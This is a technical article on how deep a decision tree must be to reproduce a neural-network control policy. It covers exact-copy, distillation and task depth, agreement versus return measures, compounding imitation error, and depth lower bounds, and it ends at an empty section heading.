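# How deep a decision tree must be to reproduce a learned control policy

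## What it means for a decision tree to reproduce a control policy

A control policy is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For a cart balancing a pole, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, and the action is a push left or right. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds such a rule by trial and error and usually stores it in a neural network, whose weights are hard to interpret. A decision tree expresses a rule in readable form, as yes-or-no tests on the state that lead to an action, so researchers often train a tree on the network's outputs and then study or deploy the tree. They call this distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as its surrogate. How closely the surrogate can reproduce the teacher's behaviour depends largely on the tree's depth, which is the largest number of tests on any path from its top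 to an end point.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of a control problem is the Markov decision process. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. At each step the agent (the controller, whatever its make) observes the state, acts, collects a reward and lands in a new state. The return is the total reward over an episode. The value of a policy π is its expected return, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

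J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. There may be several optimal policies. If two actions are equally good in some state, the choice between them does not affect the return, but it can change the size of the tree that represents the policy.

### Why people want a tree

One reason to reproduce a policy as a decision tree is to prove properties of the tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced a distillation method called VIPER and tested it on tasks including a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in simulation, but an automatic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The researchers located the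 region where the tree took a bad action, added a single test at the top, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, though they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The unrepaired tree had therefore matched the network's perfect score while behaving differently in a case that mattered. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) also uses trees for verification, converting the controllers of cooperating agents into trees of depth 15 and 20.

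Another reason is that someone has to implement the policy. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) concerns a language-model service that can lower the quality of its answers under heavy demand. The optimal policy is a heatmap over three variables, which is hard for practitioners to implement. A depth-1 tree that lowers quality for everyone once load passes a threshold is easy to implement, but it treats all kinds of request alike. The remedy is to fit a tree to the solved policy, so that an engineer can copy its leaves into a rulebook as rows.

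Some people want a tree so that they can understand the policy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, call a model simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand in reasonable time. Trees lose this property as they grow larger. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER, arguing that although one can always list the tests that led to an action, humans cannot carry out a deep tree's computation themselves. The size limit is a matter of taste. Vos and Verwer choose depth 3 and concede that the exact figure is debatable.

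### Tests and leaves

Each inner node of a decision tree holds a test, and each leaf specifies an action. One starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test's result, and takes the action at the leaf. A depth-0 tree is a single leaf, so it gives the same action in every state. The rule "if x ≤ 1 go right, otherwise go down" is a tree of depth 1, with one inner node and two leaves.

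The depth a tree needs to reproduce a policy depends on which tests its nodes can use. An axis-parallel tree compares one state variable with a threshold at each node, while an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. Both terms follow *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* and describe how the tests divide the state space. Axis-parallel tests cut it into boxes with sides along the axes, and oblique tests cut it into polygons or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Suppose a policy pushes left when x + y ≤ 1 and right otherwise. A single oblique test reproduces this policy, but an axis-parallel tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with steps. If x and y vary continuously, no finite number of steps matches the boundary exactly.

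*CART-ELC* (2025) reports that oblique trees perform better at smaller depth, but also that n data points in m dimensions allow up to 2ᵐ times as many distinct oblique splits as there are ways to choose m points from n. With 100 points and four variables, as in cart-pole, one node has up to about 63 million candidate oblique splits, compared with at most 396 axis-parallel ones. An oblique test is also harder to read, since a person must weigh four numbers against each other instead of looking at one.

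Another variant is the soft tree. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), each inner node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and uses the S-shaped logistic function to turn it into a probability of branching right. The tree is therefore smooth, so gradient methods can train it like a network. But if the output averages over all leaves, explaining a single decision involves every node, and depth no longer measures how much a reader has to follow. One way to avoid this is to harden the tree after training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree as the policy itself, then freezes it into an oblique tree and prunes the unnecessary branches.

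Trees also differ in what their leaves contain. A tree of depth d with a constant at each leaf has at most 2^d different outputs, which limits how closely it can reproduce a continuous action such as a force. A leaf can instead contain a linear formula. Bastani and colleagues used one test and two linear leaves for a cart-pole controller, which earned the full reward of 200. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) also puts a linear controller at every leaf and keeps it sparse, so that only a few variables enter each formula. Because linear leaves contain much of the policy, the depth of such a tree is not comparable with that of a tree with constant leaves. For example, a depth-0 tree with a linear leaf is already a complete linear controller.

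### From node counts to depth

Many papers report the number of nodes and leave out the depth. The conversion is simple for binary trees in which every inner node has two branches. Start with a single leaf. Each new test replaces one leaf by an inner node with two leaves below it, so the number of leaves is always one more than the number of inner nodes. A tree with N nodes in total therefore has (N + 1)/2 leaves. Since a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves,

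depth ≥ log₂((N + 1)/2), rounded up.

Some authors count all nodes and others count only the inner ones, so counts for the same tree can differ by a factor of about two. The table applies the conversion to trees from three of the works above. The navigation tree exactly copies an optimal policy. Vos and Verwer obtained this tree with dtControl, which turns a given policy into a tree.

| Tree | Reported size | Leaves | Least possible depth |
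|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 2 | 1 |
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes | 16 | 4 |
| Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 385 | 9 |
| Navigation in a 5×5×5 grid, Vos and Verwer | 68 inner nodes | 69 | 7 |
| Multi-agent controller, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* | about 1,800 inner nodes | about 1,801 | 11 |

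The last column gives the minimum depth for each leaf count, and real trees are often much deeper. The multi-agent tree has depth 15, four levels more than its leaf count requires, because it is unbalanced. A full tree of that depth would have 32,768 leaves. In the most unbalanced trees, each test splits off a single leaf, so the depth is only one less than the number of leaves.

The floor is also a property of the tree, not the policy. If a training method returns a tree with 769 nodes, a better method might return one with fewer nodes and the same behaviour. The shallowest tree is not always the smallest, either. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the firewire benchmark, its optimal tree has depth 4 and 14 inner nodes, while dtControl's has depth 7 and 12 inner nodes.

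### Three meanings of minimum depth

"How deep must the tree be?" can mean at least three things, and they can have quite different answers for the same system.

In the strictest sense, a tree reproduces a policy if it takes the teacher's action in every state. The exact-copy depth is the depth of the shallowest such tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues call a policy k-implementable if some tree of depth k, with a given class of tests, represents it exactly, and they call deciding whether such a tree exists the mapping problem. In a model with finitely many states, the exact-copy depth always exists because a tree can keep splitting until each state has its own leaf. Some definitions of "every state" are narrower. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave out goal states and states that the policy never reaches, and when they removed those from the input to dtControl, its trees shrank, in some cases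 by a factor of five to ten. Such a tree matches the teacher in normal operation, but its actions elsewhere are arbitrary, which is a drawback if a disturbance can push the system into a state that the teacher would never have entered.

Under a looser reading, the tree still learns from the teacher's answers but may make some mistakes. The distillation depth is the smallest depth at which the tree's return stays within a chosen margin of the teacher's. It depends on the margin and on how disagreement is scored; VIPER, for instance, gives more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce the return more. In practice it also depends on the training algorithm. The usual one, CART, picks its tests greedily, one at a time, and *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) points out that greedy methods do not guarantee the best tree and can do arbitrarily badly. So even if a distilled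 tree of depth 5 fails, a good copy of depth 5 may still exist.

The third reading is the task depth, which is the depth of the shallowest tree that performs well on the task, whether or not its policy matches the teacher's. Andriushchenko and colleagues study this as the synthesis problem, in which they fix a depth k and find the best k-implementable policy. The best small tree need not resemble the network. According to *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020), a policy of limited complexity may have to adopt a vastly different strategy.

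If all three share one target, the teacher's return minus the margin, the depths fall in a fixed order. An exact copy earns exactly what the teacher earns, so it qualifies as a good distilled tree. A good distilled tree reaches the target, so it also qualifies as a tree that performs well. Hence

task depth ≤ distillation depth ≤ exact-copy depth,

provided that one finds the best tree at each depth. A proof that no tree of depth k reaches the target therefore rules out depth k on all three readings. A proof that the teacher's policy is not k-implementable rules it out only for exact copies.

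### The slippery maze

Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small maze. A robot starts in the lower left corner and must reach an exit in as few steps as possible. It can move in four directions, but each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Because the robot can slip, it can reach every cell under every policy, so a tree that copies a policy cannot be made shallower by ignoring cells.

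The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and in this maze it is unique. The smallest tree with axis-parallel tests that represents it has depth 4. An exact search found that the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average, half a step or about 4% more. The depth-2 policy makes some odd moves. In the cell at x = 1, y = 2, it sends the robot right, which will most likely leave it in place, with a small chance of slipping into the cell above. The policy steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze in the upper left corner, and its actions inside that part are poor.

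The exact-copy depth of this particular policy is 4. Since no other policy achieves 12.8 steps, 4 is also the task depth when the target is the optimum. For a looser target of 13.3 steps, a tree of depth 2 is enough, and it has at most four leaves, compared with up to sixteen for a tree of depth 4.

Neither figure is a distillation depth. Measuring one would require training trees on the optimal policy's actions and letting them steer the robot. The search covered all depth-2 trees, so a depth-2 copy of the optimal policy would need at least 13.3 steps. It could need more, because a tree trained to match the optimal policy cell by cell may use up its few leaves on cells where matching makes little difference.

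### When the answers come apart

In the maze, using a shallower tree lowers the return. Where several policies are optimal, though, the exact-copy depth can exceed the task depth even though a shallower tree would lose no return. Kohler and colleagues show this in a grid of four cells, where the rule "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down" is optimal and has depth 1. Their learning algorithm found an optimal policy in all 100 runs. But when it broke ties by taking the first action on its list, it usually learned to go left in the goal cell, where all actions are equally good. That policy uses three actions and a depth-1 tree has only two leaves, so an exact copy needs depth 2. Imitation then found the optimal depth-1 tree less often than when the teacher broke ties at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger gap in their benchmarks, where a depth-2 tree can implement some optimal policies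 but even a depth-5 tree cannot implement the one computed by STORM, a standard program for solving such models.

Distillation depth and task depth can also differ. Vos and Verwer compared VIPER, which imitates a teacher, with their own method OMDT, which searches directly for the tree with the highest return. VIPER had an optimal teacher, OMDT had a full model of the task, and both were limited to trees of depth 3. In the 5×5×5 navigation task, both reached the optimal return with at most 7 inner nodes, while the exact copy had 68. But on Frozen Lake, a 12×12 grid where the agent slides and must avoid holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an optimal one. VIPER used leaves on the right-hand side of the grid, which the teacher often visits but the small tree rarely reaches, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the left.

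Xiong and colleagues call this an imitation gap and argue for optimising trees directly because of it. Their advice is sound when a full model of the system is available, which OMDT requires and VIPER does not, but the case is weaker without one. When Kohler and colleagues tried to learn trees directly by reinforcement learning on their four-cell grid, one standard algorithm found the optimal depth-1 tree in only 3% of runs. They recommend that the field concentrate on imitation, or on trees whose shape the designer fixes in advance. A small task depth guarantees that a good shallow tree exists, but finding it can be harder than copying a policy that already works.

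## How agreement between a tree and a policy is measured

Researchers measure the difference between a tree and its teacher in several ways, and these measures can rank the same two trees in opposite orders. In the formulas here, π* is the teacher, π̂ is the tree, and J is the expected undiscounted return over T steps.

### Counting matching actions

When actions are discrete, the simplest score is action agreement, which many papers call fidelity. It is the share of states in which tree and teacher choose the same action:

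A(π̂) = Pr [ π̂(s) = π*(s) ], with s drawn from a distribution μ

Agreement depends heavily on the choice of μ. Most papers take the states from the teacher's own episodes. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* trains trees on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and computes agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs. This is easy to compute because it is the ordinary test accuracy of a classifier, but it doesn't measure agreement in states that the teacher avoids. A tree can also score well easily if the teacher keeps taking the same action. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, one teacher studied in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree of depth 0 agrees with it perfectly.

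A tree can agree with its teacher on nearly all of the teacher's states and still control badly. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020), trees were trained to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with their teachers on more than 99.9% of unseen test states, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

One can instead measure agreement on the states that the tree visits when it is in control, which are the states that matter if the tree is to replace the teacher. This requires running the tree and querying the teacher for its action in each state. Each tree then has its own set of test states, so the scores of two trees are not strictly comparable. A high score can also be misleading. If a tree drives a car into a ditch and then brakes, and the teacher would also brake there, every further step in the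 ditch counts as a match.

A third choice is a uniform grid over the state space. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) used 100 values for each of the two variables in mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and 10 values for each of the four variables in cart-pole. A grid includes states that neither policy reaches in its episodes, but it gives every point equal weight. Cart-pole episodes start within 0.05 of zero in every variable, while the grid extends to cart positions of ±2.4. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that many grid points rarely occur in real episodes, which may be why agreement and reward did not match up well for their soft trees. Grids also quickly become impossible as variables are added, since 10 values for each of the 50 inputs of the multi-agent controllers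 above would require 10⁵⁰ points.

### How small errors compound

A controller's mistake changes the state it meets next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. The controller's new state may be unlike anything in its training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives bounds on how much such mistakes can worsen the controller's performance.

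Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the tree disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the teacher's states, averaged over the T steps. Up to the first disagreement, tree and teacher go through the same states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the tree's error rate on the teacher's states at step t. Summed over all steps, the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε. After it, the tree may do everything wrong for the rest of the episode, which costs at most T. Hence

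J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ T²ε.

With 99.9% agreement and 200 steps, the tree may lose up to 40 of 200 points. With 1,000 steps, it may lose all 1,000 points, so 99.9% agreement guarantees nothing about the score. Ross and colleagues note that this worst-case bound is tight, because on some problems the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

If ε is instead the error rate on the tree's own states, the bound becomes

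J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But as Bastani and colleagues point out, in cart-pole one wrong push can forfeit all later reward if the pole falls. Then u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

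The second bound is the reason for DAgger, an algorithm from Ross and colleagues that lets the learner act, asks the teacher to label the states it reaches, adds them to the training data and retrains. VIPER is a variant of DAgger. Later theory has made DAgger's advantage less clear. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that plain behaviour cloning, which trains only on recordings of the teacher, loses at most about |S|T²/N for a deterministic teacher, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of recorded episodes. In the worst case, querying the teacher does not improve on this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that DAgger's observed gains may have causes other than the horizon, since the experiments typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function.

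Bounds of this kind mostly concern a learner with too little data. As N grows, |S|T²/N goes to zero, but a shallow tree's error may stay above zero because the tree may be unable to represent the teacher, however many episodes it trains on. The choice of training states also determines where such a tree's few leaves go, so DAgger could still help.

### Squared error for continuous actions

If the action is a force or a torque, tree and teacher will almost never choose exactly the same number. The usual score is then the mean squared error on n test states:

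MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖π̂(sᵢ) − π*(sᵢ)‖²

*ORCAID* (2026), which builds rule-based surrogates for continuous control, reports this error alongside each surrogate's reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports R², which relates the error to how much the teacher's torque varies. The tree in that paper chooses among a fixed set of torques, so some squared error is unavoidable even if it always picks the torque nearest the teacher's.

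A small error in every state can give the same mean squared error (MSE) as a large error in a few states. A tree whose torque is off by 0.1 in every state has an MSE of 0.01. So does a tree that is right in 99% of states and off by 1 in the rest. If that 1% contains the moments when the pole is about to fall, the second tree fails, but the first may still balance the pole.

A high R² can hide a similar problem in tasks other than control. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict a number. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, possibly because that advantage lay in the small part of the output they missed. In several cases, they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly.

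Compounding can also be much worse with continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in operation can be exponentially larger, as a function of the horizon, than the error on the teacher's states. This happens even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with a teacher that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either teacher.

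This theorem applies to smooth, deterministic imitators, such as a soft tree that averages its leaves. It does not apply to an ordinary tree with constant leaves, because that tree's output jumps at each threshold. For systems that may be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy that learns only from recordings, including an ordinary tree, can avoid exponential growth in error. Distillation can avoid this because one can usually query the teacher in new states.

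### Letting the tree take control

A closed-loop test, in which the tree controls the system itself, directly shows the effect of the tree's errors. *ORCAID* reports the ratio of returns, J(π̂)/J(π*). The physics-aware study reports the mean return over 50 episodes and the share of episodes in which the tree keeps the system balanced for 1,000 steps.

The ratio of a surrogate's return to its teacher's is meaningful only if a return of zero is meaningful. If the teacher earns 50 points and the surrogate earns 99, the ratio is 198%. Adding a bonus of 200 points to every episode lowers it to 299/250, or 120%, without changing either policy. If the teacher's return is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value, and if it is negative, a higher ratio means a worse surrogate. Vos and Verwer's scale, which runs from a random policy to an optimal one, avoids these problems but requires an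 optimal policy.

Policies with equal returns can also behave differently. In cart-pole, the reward only requires that the pole stay above a given height. Bastani and colleagues found that their tree and its teacher both earned the full 200 points, but that neither was stable in the control engineer's sense of settling into the upright position. To get a stable tree, they had to train a new one on a different teacher.

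Dahlin and colleagues tried a score that is more demanding than the average return. They start both controllers from each of m grid points, record the return V from each, and compute

NRMSE = √[ (1/m) Σₛ (V_teacher(s) − V_tree(s))² ] / maxₛ |V_tree(s)|.

This error is above zero when a tree does better than the teacher from some starts and worse from others, even if their average returns match. In mountain car, however, the error barely changed with tree depth, and simple agreement on the grid predicted reward better. The error also has the same weakness as the grid, because many of the starting points are states the controllers would rarely reach.

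### Weighting each error by its cost

Agreement counts every wrong action equally. Bastani and colleagues instead charge each one for the return it loses. Let V*ₜ(s) be the return the teacher still expects from state s at step t, and let Q*ₜ(s, a) be the return if the controller takes action a now and the teacher takes over afterwards. The loss of the tree in state s is

ℓₜ(s, π̂) = V*ₜ(s) − Q*ₜ(s, π̂(s)).

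It is zero wherever the tree agrees with the teacher, and also wherever a different action is just as good. The overall loss ℓ(π̂) is the average of this quantity over the T steps, with the states drawn from the tree's own episodes. Their lemma states that

T · ℓ(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂).

The cost-weighted loss, summed over the horizon, equals the return that the tree loses relative to the teacher. Q*ₜ(s, a) is the reward in s plus the teacher's expected return from the next state, so the loss at step t is the teacher's value of the present state, minus the reward, minus the teacher's value of the next state. Summing these losses along the tree's episode cancels every state's value except the first, because each later value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum is therefore the teacher's return from the start minus the rewards the tree collected.

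The lemma holds for poor teachers too. If the tree takes a better action than the teacher would have, the loss in that state is negative, so the tree can perform better than the teacher overall.

This identity does not make the loss easy to compute, because that requires the states the tree itself visits and the teacher's Q-values. In training, VIPER uses a simpler weight, V*(s) − minₐ Q*(s, a), which is the return lost by taking the worst action in a state. A state where every action is about equally good gets almost no weight. But where a disastrous action is available, a slightly wrong action counts as much as the disastrous one. If the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER replaces the Q-values with the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives to each action, which is closer to the teacher's confidence than to a measured return.

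### The corridor example

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show how far agreement and return can diverge. An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor whose cells are numbered from −k to k. Going down from cell −(k−1) earns a reward of T, and reaching cell k at the right-hand end earns T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. Every other cell gives no reward. The horizon is T = 3(k+1), which is long enough to turn back from almost anywhere. The teacher walks left to cell −(k−1) and goes down.

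In this example, k = 9, so T = 30, and α = 0.5. The teacher goes left eight times, goes down from cell −8 and earns 30. "Always left" also reaches cell −8, but goes left again, misses the exit and earns nothing. "Always right" walks to the other end and earns 29.5. The table gives the resulting scores, using the 19 corridor cells as the grid.

| Score | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the teacher's states | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
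| Agreement on its own states | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Agreement on the grid | 17 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Ratio of returns | 0% | 98% |
| Return lost | 30 | 0.5 |

"Always left" has the higher agreement whichever states are used, so measuring on the tree's own states does not solve the problem. The cost-weighted loss ranks the two correctly because it assigns all 30 points to the one error "Always left" makes, in cell −8. "Always right" makes nine errors, but the first eight add nothing to the loss because the teacher could still turn round and reach the better exit in time. The ninth, the step from cell 8 into cell 9, adds 0.5.

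Both policies are trees with a single leaf (depth 0), and choosing between them by agreement would select "always left", which earns nothing. As k increases, its agreement approaches 100% while its return stays at zero.

### Steps until the first disagreement

Some people want to prove things about the network by analysing the tree. For them the return is of little use, and so is average agreement, because the proof usually concerns a sequence of states from the start of an episode. Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, therefore count how long the tree follows the teacher before it first departs. For a teacher's episode with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the non-divergent path length is

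L = the largest t such that π̂(sₙ) = aₙ for every n ≤ t,

or 0 if the first action already differs. In the corridor, "always left" has a path length of 8 and "always right" has 0.

The expected length of a run before the first disagreement is the same whether the teacher or the tree is in control, because until then both produce the same states with the same probabilities. This measure therefore doesn't require choosing between the teacher's states and the tree's.

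The measure is very strict because the count ends at the first error, whether harmless or fatal. If a tree errs independently in 1% of states, the expected path length in a 200-step episode is only about 86.

The algorithms with the best guarantees on return can do badly by this standard. On cart-pole, with equal amounts of training data, Abdelzad and colleagues found that trees from DAgger and VIPER had much higher error rates than trees from plain behaviour cloning, with peaks before step 20. Bastani and colleagues had verified their cart-pole tree for its first ten steps, but that proof does not necessarily hold for the network.

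In Pong, no tree can copy the teacher exactly, however deep it is, because the teacher's input is images, while the tree's is seven whole numbers computed from four successive frames. Different images can produce the same seven numbers, and if the teacher acts differently in them, any tree must get one of them wrong. With behaviour cloning, the path length fell to nearly zero in episodes of about 1,600 steps. Abdelzad and colleagues did better by training only on the part of each episode before the tree diverges, plus one more step. A tree can still play Pong perfectly without copying the teacher exactly, as the VIPER tree does with the same kind of input.

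### Agreement and return in trained systems

Recent experiments have found the same reversal outside the artificial corridor case. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues trained teachers with standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land softly between two flags. They ran each teacher, recorded its state-action pairs, and fitted three surrogates to all of them: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. They then measured agreement and the ratio of returns.

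On LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN teacher on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression agreed on 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the teacher's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic.

The DQN teacher behind the 198.4% was one of the weaker ones, so there was room to improve on it, and dividing by its low return inflates the ratio. With the stronger PPO teacher, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the teacher's return and the tree kept 81.8%. The trees printed in the paper are cut to depth 3 for readability, but the scores come from the full, unpruned trees, so the tree's poor result is not a sign that it was too shallow. A more likely reason, which the experiment does not test, is that landing depends on combinations of speed, height and angle. A weighted sum can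 capture these directly, but a tree that splits on one variable at a time can only approximate them.

An earlier version of the method shows an even wider gap. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, report one surrogate with 82.9% agreement and a low return, and another with 54.7% agreement and a higher return than its teacher. That version trained its surrogates on a small set of states near the borders between actions (36 of them in Ms. Pac-Man), so neither surrogate copies its teacher very well.

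Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a decision tree to imitate a teacher network that reroutes electricity to prevent overloads. The tree agreed with the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, almost the same agreement as the LunarLander tree. The LunarLander tree earned less than half of its teacher's return, but the power-grid tree earned 23.3% more reward than its teacher over 100 held-out episodes. It also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, agreed with the teacher in only 63.3% of states but earned practically the same reward as the single tree.

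Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better partly because the teacher had not finished training and still chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Where the tree disagreed with the teacher, it may therefore have avoided some of the teacher's mistakes. The tree earned a higher reward but was not safer at every moment. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit.

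### Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether the power-grid tree is a success depends on its purpose. Bewley uses a distinction that Zhou drew in 2004 between using a neural network to obtain good rules and extracting rules to understand the network. For the first purpose, only the rules' performance matters, because the network is just a means of obtaining them. When the purpose is to understand a network that stays in use, only the rules' agreement with it matters. A surrogate that outperforms the network is then a bad result, because it hides the weaknesses that the explanation should reveal.

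The power-grid tree illustrates this argument. The policy network relies mostly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree relies mostly on which element is connected to which busbar. An engineer who read the tree to learn why the network acts as it does would therefore get the wrong explanation. The tree is still an attractive replacement for the network because it is readable and earns more reward.

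*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that existing methods focus too much on reward, and adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the squared difference between the surrogate's and the teacher's action probabilities. This should produce better explanations, but it also pushes the surrogate to copy any flaws in the teacher.

Bewley holds that there is no coherent halfway point, and that one should not test an explanatory tree by letting it control the system. The first claim is mostly right, since a tree cannot both correct a teacher's mistakes and reproduce them. The second goes too far. The driving trees with 99.9% agreement looked like excellent explanations, and their errors became apparent only when they were used to drive. A crash is a reason to look for the states in which the tree is wrong, even if they are few, because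 they may be the ones a reader most needs to understand. Measuring agreement on selected states of special interest, as Bewley suggests, would serve the same purpose, provided one knows in advance which states those are.

Bewley also criticises Bastani and colleagues for proving properties of the tree as if they were properties of the network. That seems unfair, since their stated aim was to learn policies that are themselves easy to verify. But the criticism does apply to anyone who verifies the tree and keeps using the network.

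### What a minimum depth depends on

The least sufficient depth is easy to work out by hand for the corridor with k = 9 and α = 0.5, as before, when the trees test only the cell number x.

| Requirement | Least depth | A tree that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action in all 19 cells | 2 | Split at −7.5, then at −8.5 and 8.5 |
| Teacher's action in every cell the teacher visits | 1 | Down if x ≤ −7.5, otherwise left |
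| The teacher's full return | 1 | The same tree |
| At least 98% of the teacher's return | 0 | Always right |
| At least 85% agreement on the teacher's states | 0 | Always left, which earns nothing |

The minimum depth ranges from 0 to 2 across the rows, even though the policy and the class of trees are the same in each. A minimum depth is therefore defined only when the measure, the distribution of states and the tolerance are specified. If the measure is agreement alone, a tree of the minimum depth may still fail at the task.

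## Mathematical bounds on the depth a tree needs

A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so a tree that exactly reproduces a policy with m different actions needs depth at least log₂ m. If the policy's regions of constant action cannot be divided into fewer than N boxes, a tree with axis-parallel splits needs depth at least log₂ N to reproduce the policy exactly.

Counting leaves can greatly underestimate the depth a tree needs. Suppose a controller with n state variables coasts inside a small box in the middle of the state space and brakes everywhere else. A leaf inside that box needs a boundary on both sides in every variable, and each axis-parallel test adds only one boundary. The depth is therefore at least 2n, although 2n + 1 leaves are enough. For cart-pole, which has four state variables, the tree needs depth 8, while counting its nine leaves gives a lower bound of only 4.

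Bounds like these are useful partly because the least depth is hard to compute directly. Hyafil and Rivest proved one version of the problem NP-complete in 1976, as Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) note in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*.

### A policy with a diagonal boundary

Suppose the teacher is again the policy that pushes left when x + y ≤ 1 and right otherwise, which a single oblique test copies exactly. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the teacher's action switches along the diagonal from the top left corner of the unit square to the bottom right. Let the error of an axis-parallel tree be the fraction of the square's area where it disagrees with the teacher. This equals one minus the action agreement under a uniform distribution.

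A simple tree of depth d uses its first d − 1 levels to cut the square into 2^(d−1) vertical strips of equal width w. Its last level splits each strip at the height where the diagonal passes through the strip's middle. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles per strip, each with two sides of length w/2, so the error per strip is w²/4. Adding up the strips gives

error = 2^(d−1) · w²/4 = 2^−(d+1).

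No other axis-parallel tree of the same depth does better. Suppose such a tree has L leaves, and the diagonal crosses one of them over a width l, measured along the x-axis. The diagonal drops one unit for every unit it moves right, so the crossing is also l high. Since the leaf is a box, it contains the whole square of side l around the crossing. The teacher pushes left in one half of that square and right in the other, but the leaf has only one action, so it is wrong on an area of at least l²/2.

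The crossings together make up the whole diagonal, so their widths add up to 1. When L numbers add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, and it is then 1/L. Hence

error ≥ ½ Σ lᵢ² ≥ 1/(2L) ≥ 2^−(d+1).

The strips reach this limit exactly. The best tree of depth 5 is wrong on 1.56% of the square and the best tree of depth 6 on 0.78%, so an error of at most 1% requires a depth of at least 6. Each further level halves the error, but no finite depth brings it to zero.

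A tree can copy the policy exactly if the variables take finitely many values. If each sensor has 1,024 possible readings, a tree of depth 11 can do this using strips one reading wide.

The bound assumes well-chosen tests. A tree that always cuts its boxes in half, alternating between x and y, uses up many leaves on regions far from the diagonal. It needs depth 11 to bring the error below 1%.

### How the states and the costs change the bound

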